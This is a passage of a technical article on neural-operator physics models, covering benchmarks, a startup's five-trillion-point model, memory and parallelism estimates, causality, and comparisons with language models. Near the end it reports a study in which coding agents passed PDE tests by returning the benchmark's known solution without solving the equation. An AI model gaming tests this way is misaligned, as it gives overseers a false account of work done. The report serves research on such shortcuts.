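| Same as in training | 24.0% | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| New combination of familiar levels | 29.8% | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| Unfamiliar starting states | 30.4% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| Unfamiliar amount of change per step | 43.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Both unfamiliar | 42.9% | 41.9% | 41.6% |

An unfamiliar amount of change per step increased the error far more than an unfamiliar starting state did. For the wave equation, it made the error about nine times as large as under familiar conditions. This is a serious weakness for models that should be able to infer the speed of a process from a few snapshots. Changing the training mixture made little difference.

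Pretraining often failed to help. Chu and colleagues compared medium-sized models with and without it on every pairing of model and equation. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of 40 cases, and raised it by about 2 percent on average. For Poseidon, it reduced the error on one equation by 38 percent but tripled it on Fisher–KPP, which describes a spreading population. Fisher–KPP was the easiest equation for most of the models, so even a tripled error there may be fairly small. MPP did worse with pretraining on six of the eight equations. Larger models usually did better, but a quarter of the medium and large versions did worse than the small version of the same model.

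These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones for MPP and Poseidon. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Herde and colleagues found the largest benefits when the new problem had few examples, and for CoDA-NO on strongly heated convection, the benefit also shrank with more examples. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned every pretrained model on the benchmark's own data, which may have left little for pretraining to add. The new equations also differ from those in the earlier tests. Together, the studies give good evidence that pretraining can reduce the data needed for related physics, but little evidence that today's models have learned laws they can apply to any system.

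No model was best on every measure. DPOT was the most accurate on the first step but lost the most accuracy under unfamiliar conditions. Poseidon's errors grew the least over time. Relative to their other results, DPOT and GPhyT were weakest on chaotic flows, while MORPH and MPP were weaker on waves. The benchmark includes neither Walrus nor a standard FNO, so it can't show whether neural operators transfer better than Transformers.

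### Learning from examples without retraining

In-context operator networks offer another way to handle a new problem. An engineer gives the trained network a few example pairs, such as five starting temperatures of a rod and the temperatures a minute later, and a new starting temperature. The network infers the operator from the pairs and applies it to the new case without changing its weights. *Chain of Operators* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy can still drop if the new problem is unlike those in training.

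They found that changing how the engineer presents the problem can recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose that the network trained on temperatures between 0 and 1, and the new rod ranges from 0 to 100 °C. A program can divide all the temperatures by 100, run the network and multiply the answer by 100. In general, it applies a reversible change F to every input and G to every output, and then undoes G:

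prediction = G⁻¹( network( pairs F(uᵢ) → G(vᵢ), new input F(u) ) )

The program can also test the network on the examples. It withholds the answer from one pair, runs the network to predict it, and measures the error. If predictions for similar rods are consistently 2 degrees too low, the program adds some or all of those 2 degrees to the new prediction.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on two types of PDE problem and on air-quality forecasts for regions outside the training data. It reduced the error in several cases, but the benefit varied by task. It needs a few solved examples of the new problem, so someone still has to run a solver or take measurements first.

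## August 2026: what the company has disclosed, and what five trillion points require

Most of the multi-physics models described so far work on fairly small grids. The main model by McCabe and colleagues, for example, takes in 16 snapshots of 128 × 128 points, about 262,000 points in all. Accelerated Understanding's model handled 19 million times as many in one query. Like those models, it covers many kinds of physics, but it works in three dimensions of space as well as time.

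### What the founders have disclosed

Anandkumar (2024) described the idea before the announcement, in slides for a US government advisory committee on AI. The slides outlined a foundation model for science and engineering that would first train on several collections of PDE solutions, including long three-dimensional trajectories at high resolution. Engineers would then fine-tune it for particular tasks. She and Jenik, who are married, founded the company at about the same time, in early 2024, according to Business Standard. They later turned down an offer to help lead Prometheus, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos.

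The company presented the model in interviews and posts rather than in a technical paper. The founders gave their most detailed account in an interview with Latent Space. Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt* is a machine-written summary of that interview, so it reports their figures but not their exact words.

According to Summify, the model has up to one trillion parameters (weights). Its context length is one trillion points in training and five trillion in use. The company processes the data in raw form, without averaging neighbouring points or grouping them into patches, as many video models do. Time is one of the four dimensions of the data, which implies that the model handles many moments in one pass instead of predicting them one after another. Dastin also reports the five-trillion figure, from tests by the company. *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list*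 (Kumar, 2026) describes it as a milestone the company had recently announced.

Measurements of most physical processes are scarce, so the company generates training data with numerical solvers. This lets it order the examples, starting with simpler equations and lower resolutions and gradually moving to harder problems. Low-resolution examples are also much quicker to make. A sample with 125 points in each of four dimensions has 4,096 times fewer points than one with 1,000 in each, so a solver could produce thousands of small samples with the computing needed for one large sample.

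Neural operator researchers have used similar methods before. In a set of slides, Jean Kossaifi, who co-wrote the practical guide to FNOs, lists "incremental training" as one way to scale them up. This usually means starting with a coarse grid and few Fourier modes, then refining the grid and adding modes as training continues. Kossaifi also lists custom code for the graphics processor, which a chart in the slides shows cutting the time for a training pass by more than three quarters.

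**Feedback from equations.** The company also uses PDEs as a direct training signal, by measuring how far the model's predictions are from satisfying them (the residual). Summify refers to physics-informed neural networks, but each of those represents only one solution, so the description fits a physics-informed neural operator better. The founders argue that this feedback is dense. Someone rating a chatbot's answer gives one overall judgement, whereas a prediction at five trillion points has a residual at every point. The founders also say that the feedback lets the model surpass the quality of its training data. Earlier research suggests that this is possible if the equation is right and the engineers compute the residual on a fine enough grid.

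**One model for several fields.** The founders report that a single large model trained on several areas of physics did better than separate models of the same size, each trained on one area. They deliberately chose areas that look different, such as semiconductors, energy and aerospace, but these still share principles, including the conservation of energy.

Because the models were the same size, the shared model's advantage can't come from having more weights. But it may have been trained on more examples in total than any specialist, or for longer. A fair test would also give each specialist as much training as the shared model received, and it's unclear from the founders' account whether they did this. Outside studies have found that shared training can help a great deal when a new problem has few examples, but sometimes makes predictions worse.

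The company is starting with semiconductors and energy. It wants to improve both the design and manufacture of chips, and hopes to help design energy equipment and analyse geological data in the search for geothermal heat and critical minerals. Dastin reports that robotics and extreme weather may follow, and that the company will sell to businesses before it considers a consumer product. Anandkumar told Business Standard that the work with chip makers is mainly on new designs, but declined to name the companies.

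### What is not public

Dastin's story and Summify's summary leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge the model:

- **The operator layer.** The company has said that it uses neural operators, but not which type. Anandkumar's group has a general method for turning existing networks into neural operators, as Caltech describes, so the layers could use Fourier modes, attention, local filters or a mixture.
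- **The training data.** There is no list of the equations and solvers, no count of the simulations, and no indication of how many were full-sized.
- **Accuracy.** Neither account gives an error rate for any problem on any grid. That the model "handled" five trillion pieces of data shows how much it can process, but not whether the answer was right.
- **The hardware.** Computing providers supplied the clusters, and Anandkumar declined to name them. The number of chips and the time per query are also missing, so nobody outside the company can work out a speed-up or a break-even point.
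- **Benchmarks.** There are no scores on public collections such as The Well and no comparison with a numerical solver.

Published designs can fill some of these gaps. The calculations in the rest of this section illustrate what a model of this size would need; they do not describe the company's system.

### What five trillion points could look like

A grid with 1,500 points in each of the four dimensions has about 5.06 trillion points (1,500⁴). A grid with 2,000 points in each of the three spatial dimensions and 625 points in time also has five trillion.

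The figure might also count values instead of points. A gas has a density, a pressure and three components of velocity. With these five variables, a grid of 1,000 points per dimension holds five trillion values. How the company counts inputs and outputs is also unclear. If the input is only the starting state, nearly all of the five trillion values are in the prediction.

Even with the one-trillion-point training context, a single sample for the new model can be almost as large as the entire training set of the 2022 FourCastNet. The 54,020 weather maps in that set hold about 1.12 trillion values.

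Going from one trillion points to five trillion requires only about 1.5 times as many points in each of the four dimensions, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. Engineers could use the extra points in two ways, each with a different risk.

One way to reach five trillion points is to cover the same region with a finer grid. Unless the model was also trained at that spacing on smaller regions, this is zero-shot super-resolution, which can miss or invent fine detail.

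The other is to keep the spacing and simulate a larger region or a longer time. A standard FNO can give wrong results on a larger region because it has a separate matrix for each number of cycles across the region. On the heated ring of length 1, a wave with one cycle shrinks to 0.674 of its height in one unit of time. On a ring twice as long, a wave with one cycle is twice as wide and shrinks only to 0.906. A layer that learned 0.674 on the shorter ring would apply it to the longer one and make the wave fade much too quickly. To avoid this, engineers have to train on regions of different sizes and give the network the size as an input, or define the weights in terms of physical wavelength.

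### Memory

A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so one variable on the 1,500-point grid takes up about 10 terabytes. AI servers often have eight chips. With 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, such a server can hold 2.3 terabytes, less than a quarter of the sample. This fits the founders' remark that their samples exceed the memory of entire nodes, the individual servers in a cluster.

The network needs far more memory than the raw data does, because every layer after the lifting step works on many functions at once. With 64 functions, a fairly modest number, the requirements are:

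| Grid | Points | One variable | 64 functions | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per dimension | 1.6 billion | 3.2 GB | 205 GB | 1 |
| 1,000 per dimension | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 128 TB | 445 |
| 1,500 per dimension | 5.06 trillion | 10.1 TB | 648 TB | 2,250 |

These are the minimum figures for holding one layer's functions at 16 bits, with no room for the weights or the next layer's functions. But a real system could use less memory per chip by computing a layer in pieces, storing numbers with 8 bits, or moving some data to the servers' ordinary memory.

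Training takes more memory than prediction. A network making a prediction can discard each layer's input once it has computed the output. Training applies the chain rule backwards through the network, which requires the intermediate results from every layer. For four layers on a trillion-point grid, these results take up 512 terabytes, the memory of nearly 1,800 chips. That is close to the memory needed for a prediction on five trillion points, which may be why the company trained on samples a fifth as large. Engineers can save memory by keeping only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the others, but this makes training slower.

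The first row of the table shows why a flexible grid is useful. Summify reports that the company reserves the five-trillion context for the hardest problems, and that lower resolutions are enough for exploring designs. A chip designer could compare a thousand layouts on a grid with 200 points per dimension, using a single processor, then check the best one on the full grid. This works only if the coarse predictions rank the layouts correctly, and they might not if the hottest spots are too small for the coarse grid to resolve.

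### Where a trillion weights could come from

In four dimensions, a Fourier layer has about width² × (modes per dimension)⁴ weights. With a width of 128 and 64 modes per dimension, one layer has 275 billion weights and four layers have 1.1 trillion. A shallow network of the original type can therefore reach the company's figure.

These weights take 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits, because storing them takes an average of one real number per complex weight. With a width of 128 and a grid of 1,500 points per dimension, one layer's functions for a single sample take about 1,300 terabytes, almost 600 times as much. They would fill 4,500 chips, while the weights would fit on eight.

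Even with this many weights, the Fourier path would not have very fine resolution. With 64 modes on a side of 1,500 grid points, the shortest waves it can handle are at least 23 points long. Smaller details would depend on the pointwise path and the nonlinear functions. Doubling the number of modes in each dimension would multiply the weights by 16, to almost 18 trillion. Compressing the matrices, as the tensorised FNO does, would allow more modes with the same number of stored weights.

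A network could also reach a trillion weights with other types of layer, such as local filters. If each filter covered five points in every dimension, or 625 points in total, a network of 100 layers would need a width of about 4,000. Storing one layer's functions on five trillion points would then take 40,000 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 140,000 chips.

So if the company ran its largest model on its largest grid, it probably did not use a plain network of that kind. The weights might belong to Fourier modes. The network might have many alternative sets of weights and use only a few for each problem, as some language models do. Or it might do most of its computation on a coarser internal grid, although that would be hard to reconcile with the description of raw, uncompressed data. The two records may also come from different models, since the founders' account does not clearly link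 them.

### Splitting one sample across many chips

The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip has a copy of the network and works on different samples, and the chips then average their changes to the weights. Another common method, model parallelism, divides the weights among chips. Kossaifi lists the two together as a way to scale up neural operators. But data parallelism fails if one sample is too large for a chip, and dividing only the weights doesn't make the sample smaller. Engineers then have to divide the sample itself, and there are several established methods for doing so. Summify reports that the company had to reinvent its sharding infrastructure for this purpose, but doesn't describe the new system.

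**Distributed Fourier transforms.** Fourier layers are hard to divide among chips because every mode depends on every point. However, a four-dimensional transform can be done as a series of one-dimensional transforms along x, y, z and t. If engineers divide the sample by time, each chip holds the whole region for a few time steps and can do the x, y and z transforms without data from other chips.

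The transform along t needs values from all the moments, which are on different chips. The chips therefore exchange data until each one has every moment for a small share of the spatial modes. Each chip sends away nearly everything it had, which takes almost six seconds if it holds 288 gigabytes and can send 50 gigabytes per second. Applying the pointwise weights W takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per layer at a width of 128. With 4,500 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes 0.04 seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

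A Fourier layer can avoid this because it discards the higher modes anyway, so each chip can drop them before the exchange. Reducing 1,500 values to 64 in each of the three spatial directions makes the data almost 13,000 times smaller, so a chip sends about 22 megabytes instead of 288 gigabytes. After multiplying the modes by their matrices, the chips exchange the results and rebuild the full grid locally.

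With 4,500 chips and only 1,500 moments, engineers would also have to divide the data along a second direction. The chips would then first exchange data after two transforms instead of three, when the data are about 550 times smaller, and this exchange would still take only about a hundredth of a second. The matrices are also easy to divide, since each chip needs only those for the modes it holds. A design that keeps all of its modes would get none of these savings.

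Conventional solvers have long run on many processors by cutting the region into blocks, a method called domain decomposition. Each processor updates its own block and needs only a thin border of values from neighbouring blocks, known as a halo. The same method works for a neural operator's local filters.

Cutting the 1,500-point grid into eight parts along each dimension gives 4,096 blocks with about 188 points per side. A halo one point deep adds about 4 percent to the data in each block, and one five points deep adds about 23 percent. Each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, so the method scales well to more chips. A thin halo is also enough for the PDE residual when its derivatives are computed from neighbouring points.

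But local filters spread information slowly. If each filter reaches five points, four layers carry information across 20 points, and crossing the whole grid takes 300 layers. The same limit applies to time, so a shallow network with only local filters could not use the starting state to predict the last moment. A model that predicts a long trajectory in one pass therefore needs some global operation. Combining local filters with a Fourier path would provide one and let engineers use both methods of dividing the sample.

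**The multi-grid tensorised FNO.** Anandkumar, Kossaifi and others have developed a third method, which gives each block a rough picture of everything around it. The network receives the block at full resolution, along with wider views centred on the same place. Each view covers a larger area on a coarser grid, so all of them have the same number of points. On a rod with 64 points, for example, the input for one block could be:

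- 8 neighbouring points at full resolution
- 8 points at twice the spacing, covering 16 of the original points
- 8 points at four times the spacing, covering 32
- 8 points at eight times the spacing, covering 64

That is 32 values instead of 64. In four dimensions the reduction is much greater. A block with an eighth of the grid's length along each dimension has 1/4,096 of the points, and all four views together have 1/1,024. On the 1,500-point grid, a block has about 1.24 billion points. Storing 64 functions at 16 bits for these points takes 158 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. Because the blocks don't exchange data between layers, engineers can process them on many chips at once or one after another on a few.

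The method suits heat, since distant fine detail has little effect on the temperature at a given place. It is less suitable for a short sound pulse that arrives from far away, because the pulse may be lost completely when the distant data is coarsened. Neighbouring blocks can also be slightly inconsistent where they meet. Because the method coarsens distant data, it fits the founders' description of processing everything in raw form less well than the other two approaches do.

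### One pass or many steps

A model can predict a whole trajectory at once or in a rollout, one short step at a time. Anandkumar's 2024 plan included long trajectories, and the context lengths suggest that the company chose to predict them at once. This choice affects accuracy, memory use and whether the prediction is consistent with cause and effect.

In a rollout, each error becomes part of the next input. If a model makes a wave 1 percent too high at every step, the wave is about 10 percent too high after ten steps and 170 percent too high after 100. A one-pass model never uses its own predictions as input. Its training compares the prediction for every moment with the correct answer, so the network learns to predict late moments directly.

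Chaotic flows remain difficult because they amplify small errors in the starting state, whether the model works in one pass or in steps. A stepwise rollout may produce a realistic flow with the eddies in the wrong places, while a one-pass model trained on squared error tends to blur later moments, as such training does in weather forecasts.

In the first FNO paper, the one-pass version was less accurate than the step-by-step one on turbulent flows when training data was limited. A one-pass model has to learn how the starting state affects every later moment, while a step-by-step model can learn the same short step from every part of a trajectory. So the one-pass approach probably needs more training samples, and each sample is much larger.

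A one-pass model also predicts only a fixed span of time. To predict further, engineers have to use the last moments of its output as a new starting state, which is a rollout with very long steps.

A single snapshot of the grid, at 1,500 points per side, has 3.4 billion points. With 64 functions, it takes 432 gigabytes of memory and fits on two chips, whereas the full trajectory needs 2,250 chips. This difference is the main practical argument for a rollout.

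But a rollout has to take its 1,500 steps in order, however many chips are available. A one-pass model can compute all the moments in parallel, so with enough chips it may finish much sooner. The difference in memory also shrinks in training. Engineers often train a rollout model on several steps in a row to make it more stable, and applying the chain rule then requires the intermediate results from each step. Training through all 1,500 steps would take about as much memory as training a one-pass model of the same width and depth.

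One compromise between the two is for a model to predict 50 moments at a time and repeat this 30 times. It would need a thirtieth of the memory of a full one-pass prediction and would take in its own output only 29 times.

A rollout respects causality automatically if each step uses only earlier moments. A Fourier layer that treats time as a dimension can violate causality because its waves extend across the whole trajectory, so its output for 9 a.m. can depend on its input for 3 p.m. the same day.

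This makes no difference if the starting state is the only input, because then there is no later information to use. But many engineering problems have inputs that change over time. For example, if a chip's workload is the same in two simulations until noon and different afterwards, the true temperatures are identical all morning. A one-pass model could predict different morning temperatures because its input includes the afternoon workload.

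A layer in time is causal if its kernel is zero whenever the input comes later than the output. A standard Fourier layer with a limited number of modes cannot be exactly causal. If its modes have up to 64 cycles, its kernel is a sum of waves that can be zero at no more than 128 points along the time axis, unless it is zero everywhere. A causal kernel on a trajectory of 1,500 moments would have to be zero at hundreds of them.

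Engineers can instead set the unwanted part of the kernel to zero directly and add padding so the end of the trajectory does not wrap around to the beginning. Full padding would double the length of the time axis and turn five trillion points into ten trillion. The kernel would also contain high frequencies again, so the chips could no longer discard as much data before each exchange.

Another option is to rely on training. All the examples from a solver respect causality, so a model that fits them well should come close to respecting it too. Summify lists causality among the principles that the founders say a network can learn from different kinds of physics. But a learned principle holds only approximately and may fail for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can check this without a solver by running the model on both workloads and comparing the morning temperatures, since any difference is an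 error.

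## How the model differs from ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT and Claude are also deep neural networks trained by gradient descent, but they predict text. A chip designer can ask either about overheating and get an explanation, a formula or a working program. Accelerated Understanding's model is meant to return the chip's temperatures directly.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for its Gemini models, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a learned list of numbers for each one.

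These lists pass through many layers. In a Transformer, each layer has a small network that processes every token separately, and an attention step that passes information between tokens. For attention, the layer computes three new lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of another token j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After scaling, this gives a score sᵢⱼ. The layer then turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

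wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

new listᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the sentence "The chip overheated because its fan stopped", suppose that "its" has a score of 2.08 with "chip" and 0 with "overheated" and "because", ignoring the other words. The exponentials of these scores are 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The new list for "its" therefore comes mostly from "chip", the word it refers to. Training fixes the rules for computing queries, keys and values, but the scores, and therefore the weights, depend on the text.

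After the last layer, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs.

A language model generates text as a rollout, so an early mistake becomes part of the later input, as in a step-by-step weather forecast. But the model can sometimes recognise a mistake and correct it later. Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Many also work as agents that can use tools, for example to run a program and read its output.

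### Text and fields compared

| | Language model | Accelerated Understanding's model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, and often images | Functions, such as a starting state or the shape of an object |
| Output | Text, one token at a time | Physical quantities at many places and moments, apparently in one pass |
| What it predicts | The probability of each possible next token | The value of each quantity at each point |
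| Training data | Mostly text and code | Mostly results from numerical solvers |
| Feedback in training | The actual next token, then ratings and automatic tests of whole answers | The solver's results and the PDE residual |
| Ways to check an answer | Look up the facts, run the code, or use a proof checker | Compute the residual, run a solver, or do an experiment |

Business Standard describes language models as probabilistic, in contrast to the physics model. A language model can give different answers to the same question, while a neural operator usually gives the same field for the same input. But physics sometimes requires probabilities too. FourCastNet 3 takes in random patterns to produce a range of possible weather.

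The amounts of training data are hard to compare. Anandkumar calls FourCastNet's roughly 50,000 samples minuscule next to the web-scale text that language models learn from. But those samples contain more than a trillion values, which is much closer to the trillions of tokens used to train large language models. Many of the weather values add little information, though, because the network could infer them from neighbouring values.

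In the first stage of training, a language model gets feedback at every token, because the text shows which one came next. Feedback becomes sparse later, when a whole answer gets a single rating or a pass or fail, so the founders' contrast between dense feedback from equations and sparse feedback from people applies mainly to that later stage. The residual does have an advantage over a single score because it is differentiable. A program can calculate how each weight should change to reduce the residual, whereas a poor rating for an essay doesn't identify the bad sentence.

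Some text can also be checked in detail. Lean, a program for formal proofs, can check every step that a language model proposes. In NetEase's *AI读完了互联网，才发现真实世界更难* (2026), an interview published in Chinese translation, Anandkumar describes using Lean on neural networks too. Her group's TorchLean lets engineers write a network inside Lean and prove, for example, how much its output can change if its input changes by a given amount. Such a proof shows that the network is stable, which would be valuable if the network helps control a reactor, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions are right.

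### The cost of full attention

Full attention compares every item with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the work. A prompt of one million tokens has 10¹² pairs. If each of the five trillion points in the company's largest query were a token, there would be

(5 × 10¹²)² = 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs

in every layer. The fast Fourier transform needs on the order of n log₂ n steps for each function, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. That is less than a hundred-billionth of the number of pairs.

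With lists of 128 numbers, each pair takes about 512 operations, half to compute the score and half to add the value to the average. One layer would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. The 4,500 chips from the earlier memory estimate, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would take about 90 years to run it.

This is the reasoning behind Anandkumar's remark to Latent Space that engineers should "forget ever having a transformer for anything of this scale". She was talking about inputs of hundreds of billions to a trillion points, and added that all the computing power in the world would not be enough. That is an exaggeration for a single prediction, since ten million chips could compute a layer at one trillion points in about 14 hours. But training takes roughly three times as much computation per sample as prediction, so training a four-layer network once on 10,000 such samples would take the same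 chips almost 200 years.

So the remark is right about training with full attention between all the points. The introduction to NetEase's translation also gives the remark this narrower meaning. It says that global attention takes far too much computation when every grid point is treated as a token, but that Transformers have not failed.

### How Transformers avoid comparing every pair

Developers of language models already avoid some of this computation. *Primers • Gemma 4* explains that Google's Gemma 4 alternates layers of full attention with layers in which each token attends only to others within a window of w tokens. This reduces the number of comparisons in those layers from n² to n × w. With a million tokens and a window of 1,000, that is a reduction from 10¹² to 10⁹.

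Multi-physics Transformers use patches and similar shortcuts. A patch with 16 points along each of four dimensions contains 65,536 points, so five trillion points make about 76 million patches and 5.8 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Even with 4,096 numbers per patch, the 4,500 chips could compare all the pairs for one layer in about 21 seconds. The drawback is a loss of detail, because those 4,096 numbers have to represent 65,536 points. That should be easy for a smooth temperature field and much harder for a turbulent flow.

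Linear attention keeps the individual points but simplifies the comparison. It replaces exp(sᵢⱼ) with the product of two separate lists, φ(qᵢ) and φ(kⱼ). The sum in the attention formula can then be rearranged:

Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(qᵢ) · Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼ

The sum on the right is the same for every i, so the layer computes it once and reuses it at all the points, and the work grows only in proportion to n. However, with 128 entries in each list, the sum is a table of 16,384 numbers, and each point gets information about the rest of the region only through this table. DeepONet has a similar weakness because it describes every solution with a limited number of shapes.

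Transolver, which sorts mesh points into groups and applies attention to the groups, has come closest to handling meshes of industrial size. Wu (2026), in *From the Transolver Family to GeoPT*, explains how it divides a large mesh among several chips. Each chip adds up the features of its own points for every group, and the chips then combine their totals. The result is the same as on one chip, and the amount of data the chips exchange depends on the number of groups, not the size of the mesh. To save memory, the latest version trains on only part of the mesh at each step. To make a prediction, it goes through all the parts and adds up their totals.

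Wu reports results on car meshes with 160 million cells. A cube with that many points would have about 543 along each side, which meets Anandkumar's threshold of "a few hundred" per dimension. A Transformer can therefore handle a detailed industrial shape if it gives up full attention. But these simulations have no time dimension, and five trillion points is about 31,000 times as many. Whether a Transformer could also handle a long, detailed trajectory would depend on how much the groups or patches can leave out.

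### Attention as a kernel integral

The two designs are also mathematically related. On a continuous region, the sum over tokens becomes an integral:

new v(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy, where κ(x, y) = exp(s(x, y)) / ∫ exp(s(x, z)) dz

Here v(y) is the value that attention computes at y. This is the kernel integral of a neural operator, with a kernel that depends on the input because the layer computes the attention scores from the input, whereas a standard Fourier layer's kernel stays fixed after training. With attention, a patch of rock that conducts water unusually well can therefore influence distant points strongly in one simulation and weakly in the next.

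Dividing by the second integral keeps the result stable on finer grids. Suppose three points on a rod have values of 90, 20 and 10, and attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their weighted average is 75. If a finer grid replaces each point with two identical ones, each new point gets half the old weight and the average is still 75.

A sentence has no such finer version, because there is nothing between its fifth and sixth words, and writing every word twice changes the text. The attention in a language model uses the same formula but has no underlying function to approximate.

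Anandkumar lists a "Transformer Neural Operator" alongside the Fourier and graph types, so the company's model might contain some form of attention. Neural operators and ordinary Transformers therefore belong to the same broad family of networks and differ in scale and structure.

One reason to build structure into a model is that data is scarce. According to Latent Space, open datasets in many areas of physics have only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A Fourier layer assumes that influence depends on displacement, while an attention layer has to learn any such pattern. The assumption helps if it is roughly true but hurts otherwise. On small grids, the Transformer by McCabe and colleagues was more accurate than an FNO of similar size, so the published evidence does not favour the Fourier layer in general. Its advantage is clearest when the grid is too large for full attention.

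### "Five million times"

Dastin reports that the model handled about five million times as much data in one query as leading language models normally do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context length of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives one million, and AI Toolbox gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. Dividing five trillion by these context lengths gives 4.8 to 5 million, so Dastin's arithmetic is right. In training, where the physics model took in one trillion points, the ratio is about one million.

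Measured in bytes, the ratio is similar. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes 18 bits, so a million tokens take up just over 2 megabytes, while five trillion 16-bit values take up 10 terabytes.

But a token usually carries much more information than a grid value. If someone deletes every second word of a contract, nobody can reliably restore it, and a single missing "not" can reverse a clause. On the heated ring, with 1,500 points and a temperature of sin(2πx), a program can delete every second value and replace it with the average of its neighbours, and every error will be less than 0.001 percent of the wave's height.

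The redundancy is even greater in four dimensions. Suppose a field contains only waves with up to 12 cycles along each dimension. In one dimension, 25 numbers describe it completely, namely its average and the amplitudes of 12 sines and 12 cosines. In four dimensions it takes 25⁴, or 390,625 numbers, however many points the grid has. That is fewer than the number of tokens in a million-token prompt. A grid with 1,500 points along each dimension would store this field as 5.06 trillion values, about 13 million for every number needed.

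A turbulent flow or a chip with fine wiring contains much shorter waves, so many more of its values matter. But if nothing outside disturbs the flow, the equation determines every later moment from the starting state and the boundary conditions, so one snapshot of 3.4 billion points fixes all 1,500 snapshots. A solver still takes a long time to compute the later ones.

The two context lengths also measure different abilities. Google Cloud's *Long context* reports that Gemini can retrieve a piece of information from its context more than 99 percent of the time. Someone who gives a language model a million tokens wants it to find and connect facts anywhere in them, while an engineer with five trillion grid points wants to cover a large region or a long time, or to resolve fine detail. The physics model's context is better compared with the grids of solvers and other physics models, and the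 model's error on those grids matters more than the length of its context.

### What language models can do in physics

Language models cannot take in a field of five trillion values, but they have become very good at physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems that a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

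One problem is to find the width of the dominant structures at a certain height in a fluid flowing over a flat plate at a Reynolds number of 160,000. The expected method is to write and run a three-dimensional simulation of the Navier–Stokes equations and measure the result. Astra answered correctly on a virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, which could not hold even one snapshot of a 1,500-point grid. But the answer is a single number, and an aircraft designer may need the pressure everywhere on the wing.

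In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) examined how agents solve PDEs. Benchmarks often start from a known solution and work backwards to the problem. For the rod with cold ends, someone might choose u = sin(πx), calculate the heat source f = π² sin(πx), and ask the agent to find u. An agent that recognizes the pattern can return sin(πx) without solving the equation.

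In a test of GPT-5.2, 1,162 of 1,450 runs passed, but 125 of those returned the known solution instead of a numerical one. When the instructions ruled this out, every program that passed had solved the equation. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fairly small, two-dimensional problems without a known formula. All 128 programs passed, and all were real solvers. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), which covers 645 problems, found that success rates dropped when programs also had to meet accuracy and speed requirements.

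Having a language model write a solver does not in itself make the solver run faster. A language model may reduce the run time by writing a more efficient solver or by finding a formula that makes the simulation unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can develop new analytical methods for difficult physics calculations. Agents can also train surrogates. *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026) presents software for building physics-informed networks and neural operators with an agent's help.

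A neural operator has nearly the opposite strengths. Once trained, it quickly returns a whole field, along with derivatives that show how to improve a design. But it cannot explain why a hot spot formed, suggest a different cooling method or ask whether the engineer meant to leave one side of the chip uninsulated. It also works only for the kinds of problem its training covered, whereas a language model can write a solver for an equation it has never seen.

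### Language, nature and the value of ideas

Dastin's story contrasts a language-centric view of intelligence, in which text contains so much of what people know that a model can learn from it to reason about almost anything, with a nature-centric view, in which a model has to learn from physical processes themselves. Anandkumar told Business Standard that models based only on language lack physical grounding and the ability "to simulate innately" what an experiment would do.

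Her description is fair if "innately" means without tools. Nobody has written down the air pressure at a billion points around a new wing, so no model can learn it from text. But the Navier–Stokes equations are published, and a language model with a computer can solve them. The results without web search suggest that models have also memorised much of the physics literature. Most of what is missing from the text is the consequences of physical laws in particular cases, which take a lot of computing to work out. A neural operator does much of that computing in advance, during training.

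Anandkumar argues more broadly that science has plenty of ideas and that testing them is the bottleneck. She compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack, and writes that it doesn't help to have AI supply a much bigger haystack. Her example is an announcement of 2.2 million new material structures found by AI, many of which did not work as predicted in later experiments.

A simple calculation shows when she is right. If one idea in 1,000 works, a laboratory needs 1,000 experiments on average for each success. Suppose a simulation passes 90 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad ones. Testing only the ideas that pass then takes about 56 experiments per success, or 334 if the simulation passes 30 percent of the bad ideas. Producing ten times as many ideas of the same quality, without screening them, would leave the number at 1,000.

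Better ideas would help as well. If one in 100 worked, the laboratory would need only 100 experiments per success, even without a simulation. But good ideas are harder to produce than average ones, which may be easy to generate. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) cites a study from language research in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than those of human experts, but slightly less feasible. That study is old for this field. More recently, Chandra and colleagues wrote, based on their own experience rather than measurement, that agents still lack physicists' "taste" in problems and tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting.

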